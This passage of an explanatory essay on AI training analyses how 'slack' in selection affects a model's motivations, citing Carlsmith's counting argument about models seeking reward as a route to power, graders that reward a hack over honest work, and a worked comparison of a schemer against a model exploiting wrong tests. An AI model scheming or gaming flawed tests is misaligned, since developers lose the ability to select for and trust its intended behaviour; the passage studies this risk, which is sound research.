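Slack leaves more of a model's final motivations to its starting point and to chance, and nothing in the definition of slack suggests that it tends to preserve good ones. Carlsmith's counting argument gives developers a reason to worry about this, because a very wide range of goals could lead a model to seek reward as a route to power. His gut estimate is about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than humans would be performing well in training substantially for that reason. Slack is less worrying to anyone who expects the starting model to have good motives.

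The argument for keeping some slack assumes that the reward is flawed. Højmark and colleagues note that if the grader's judgement differs from what the developers want, training pushes directly against the intended behaviour. They add that exposing a model to more situations may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns high reward in the new situations too. In Geodesic's simulation, more training eventually replaced honest work with the hack.

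Lower slack would also affect the larger gaps first. Model B's advantage of 0.01 from the wrong tests takes only 10,000 responses to detect if the two motivations are equally common. A schemer that also satisfies the wrong tests trails Model B only because of its extra reasoning, and that gap takes about 190 million responses to detect at the invented exchange rate. Developers who reduced slack without correcting the tests would therefore tend to select against the model that wanted to do the task long before they reliably selected against the schemer. To make the advantage from wrong tests smaller than the schemer's handicap, they would have to reduce those tests from 2 prompts in 100 to fewer than about 1 in 7,000.
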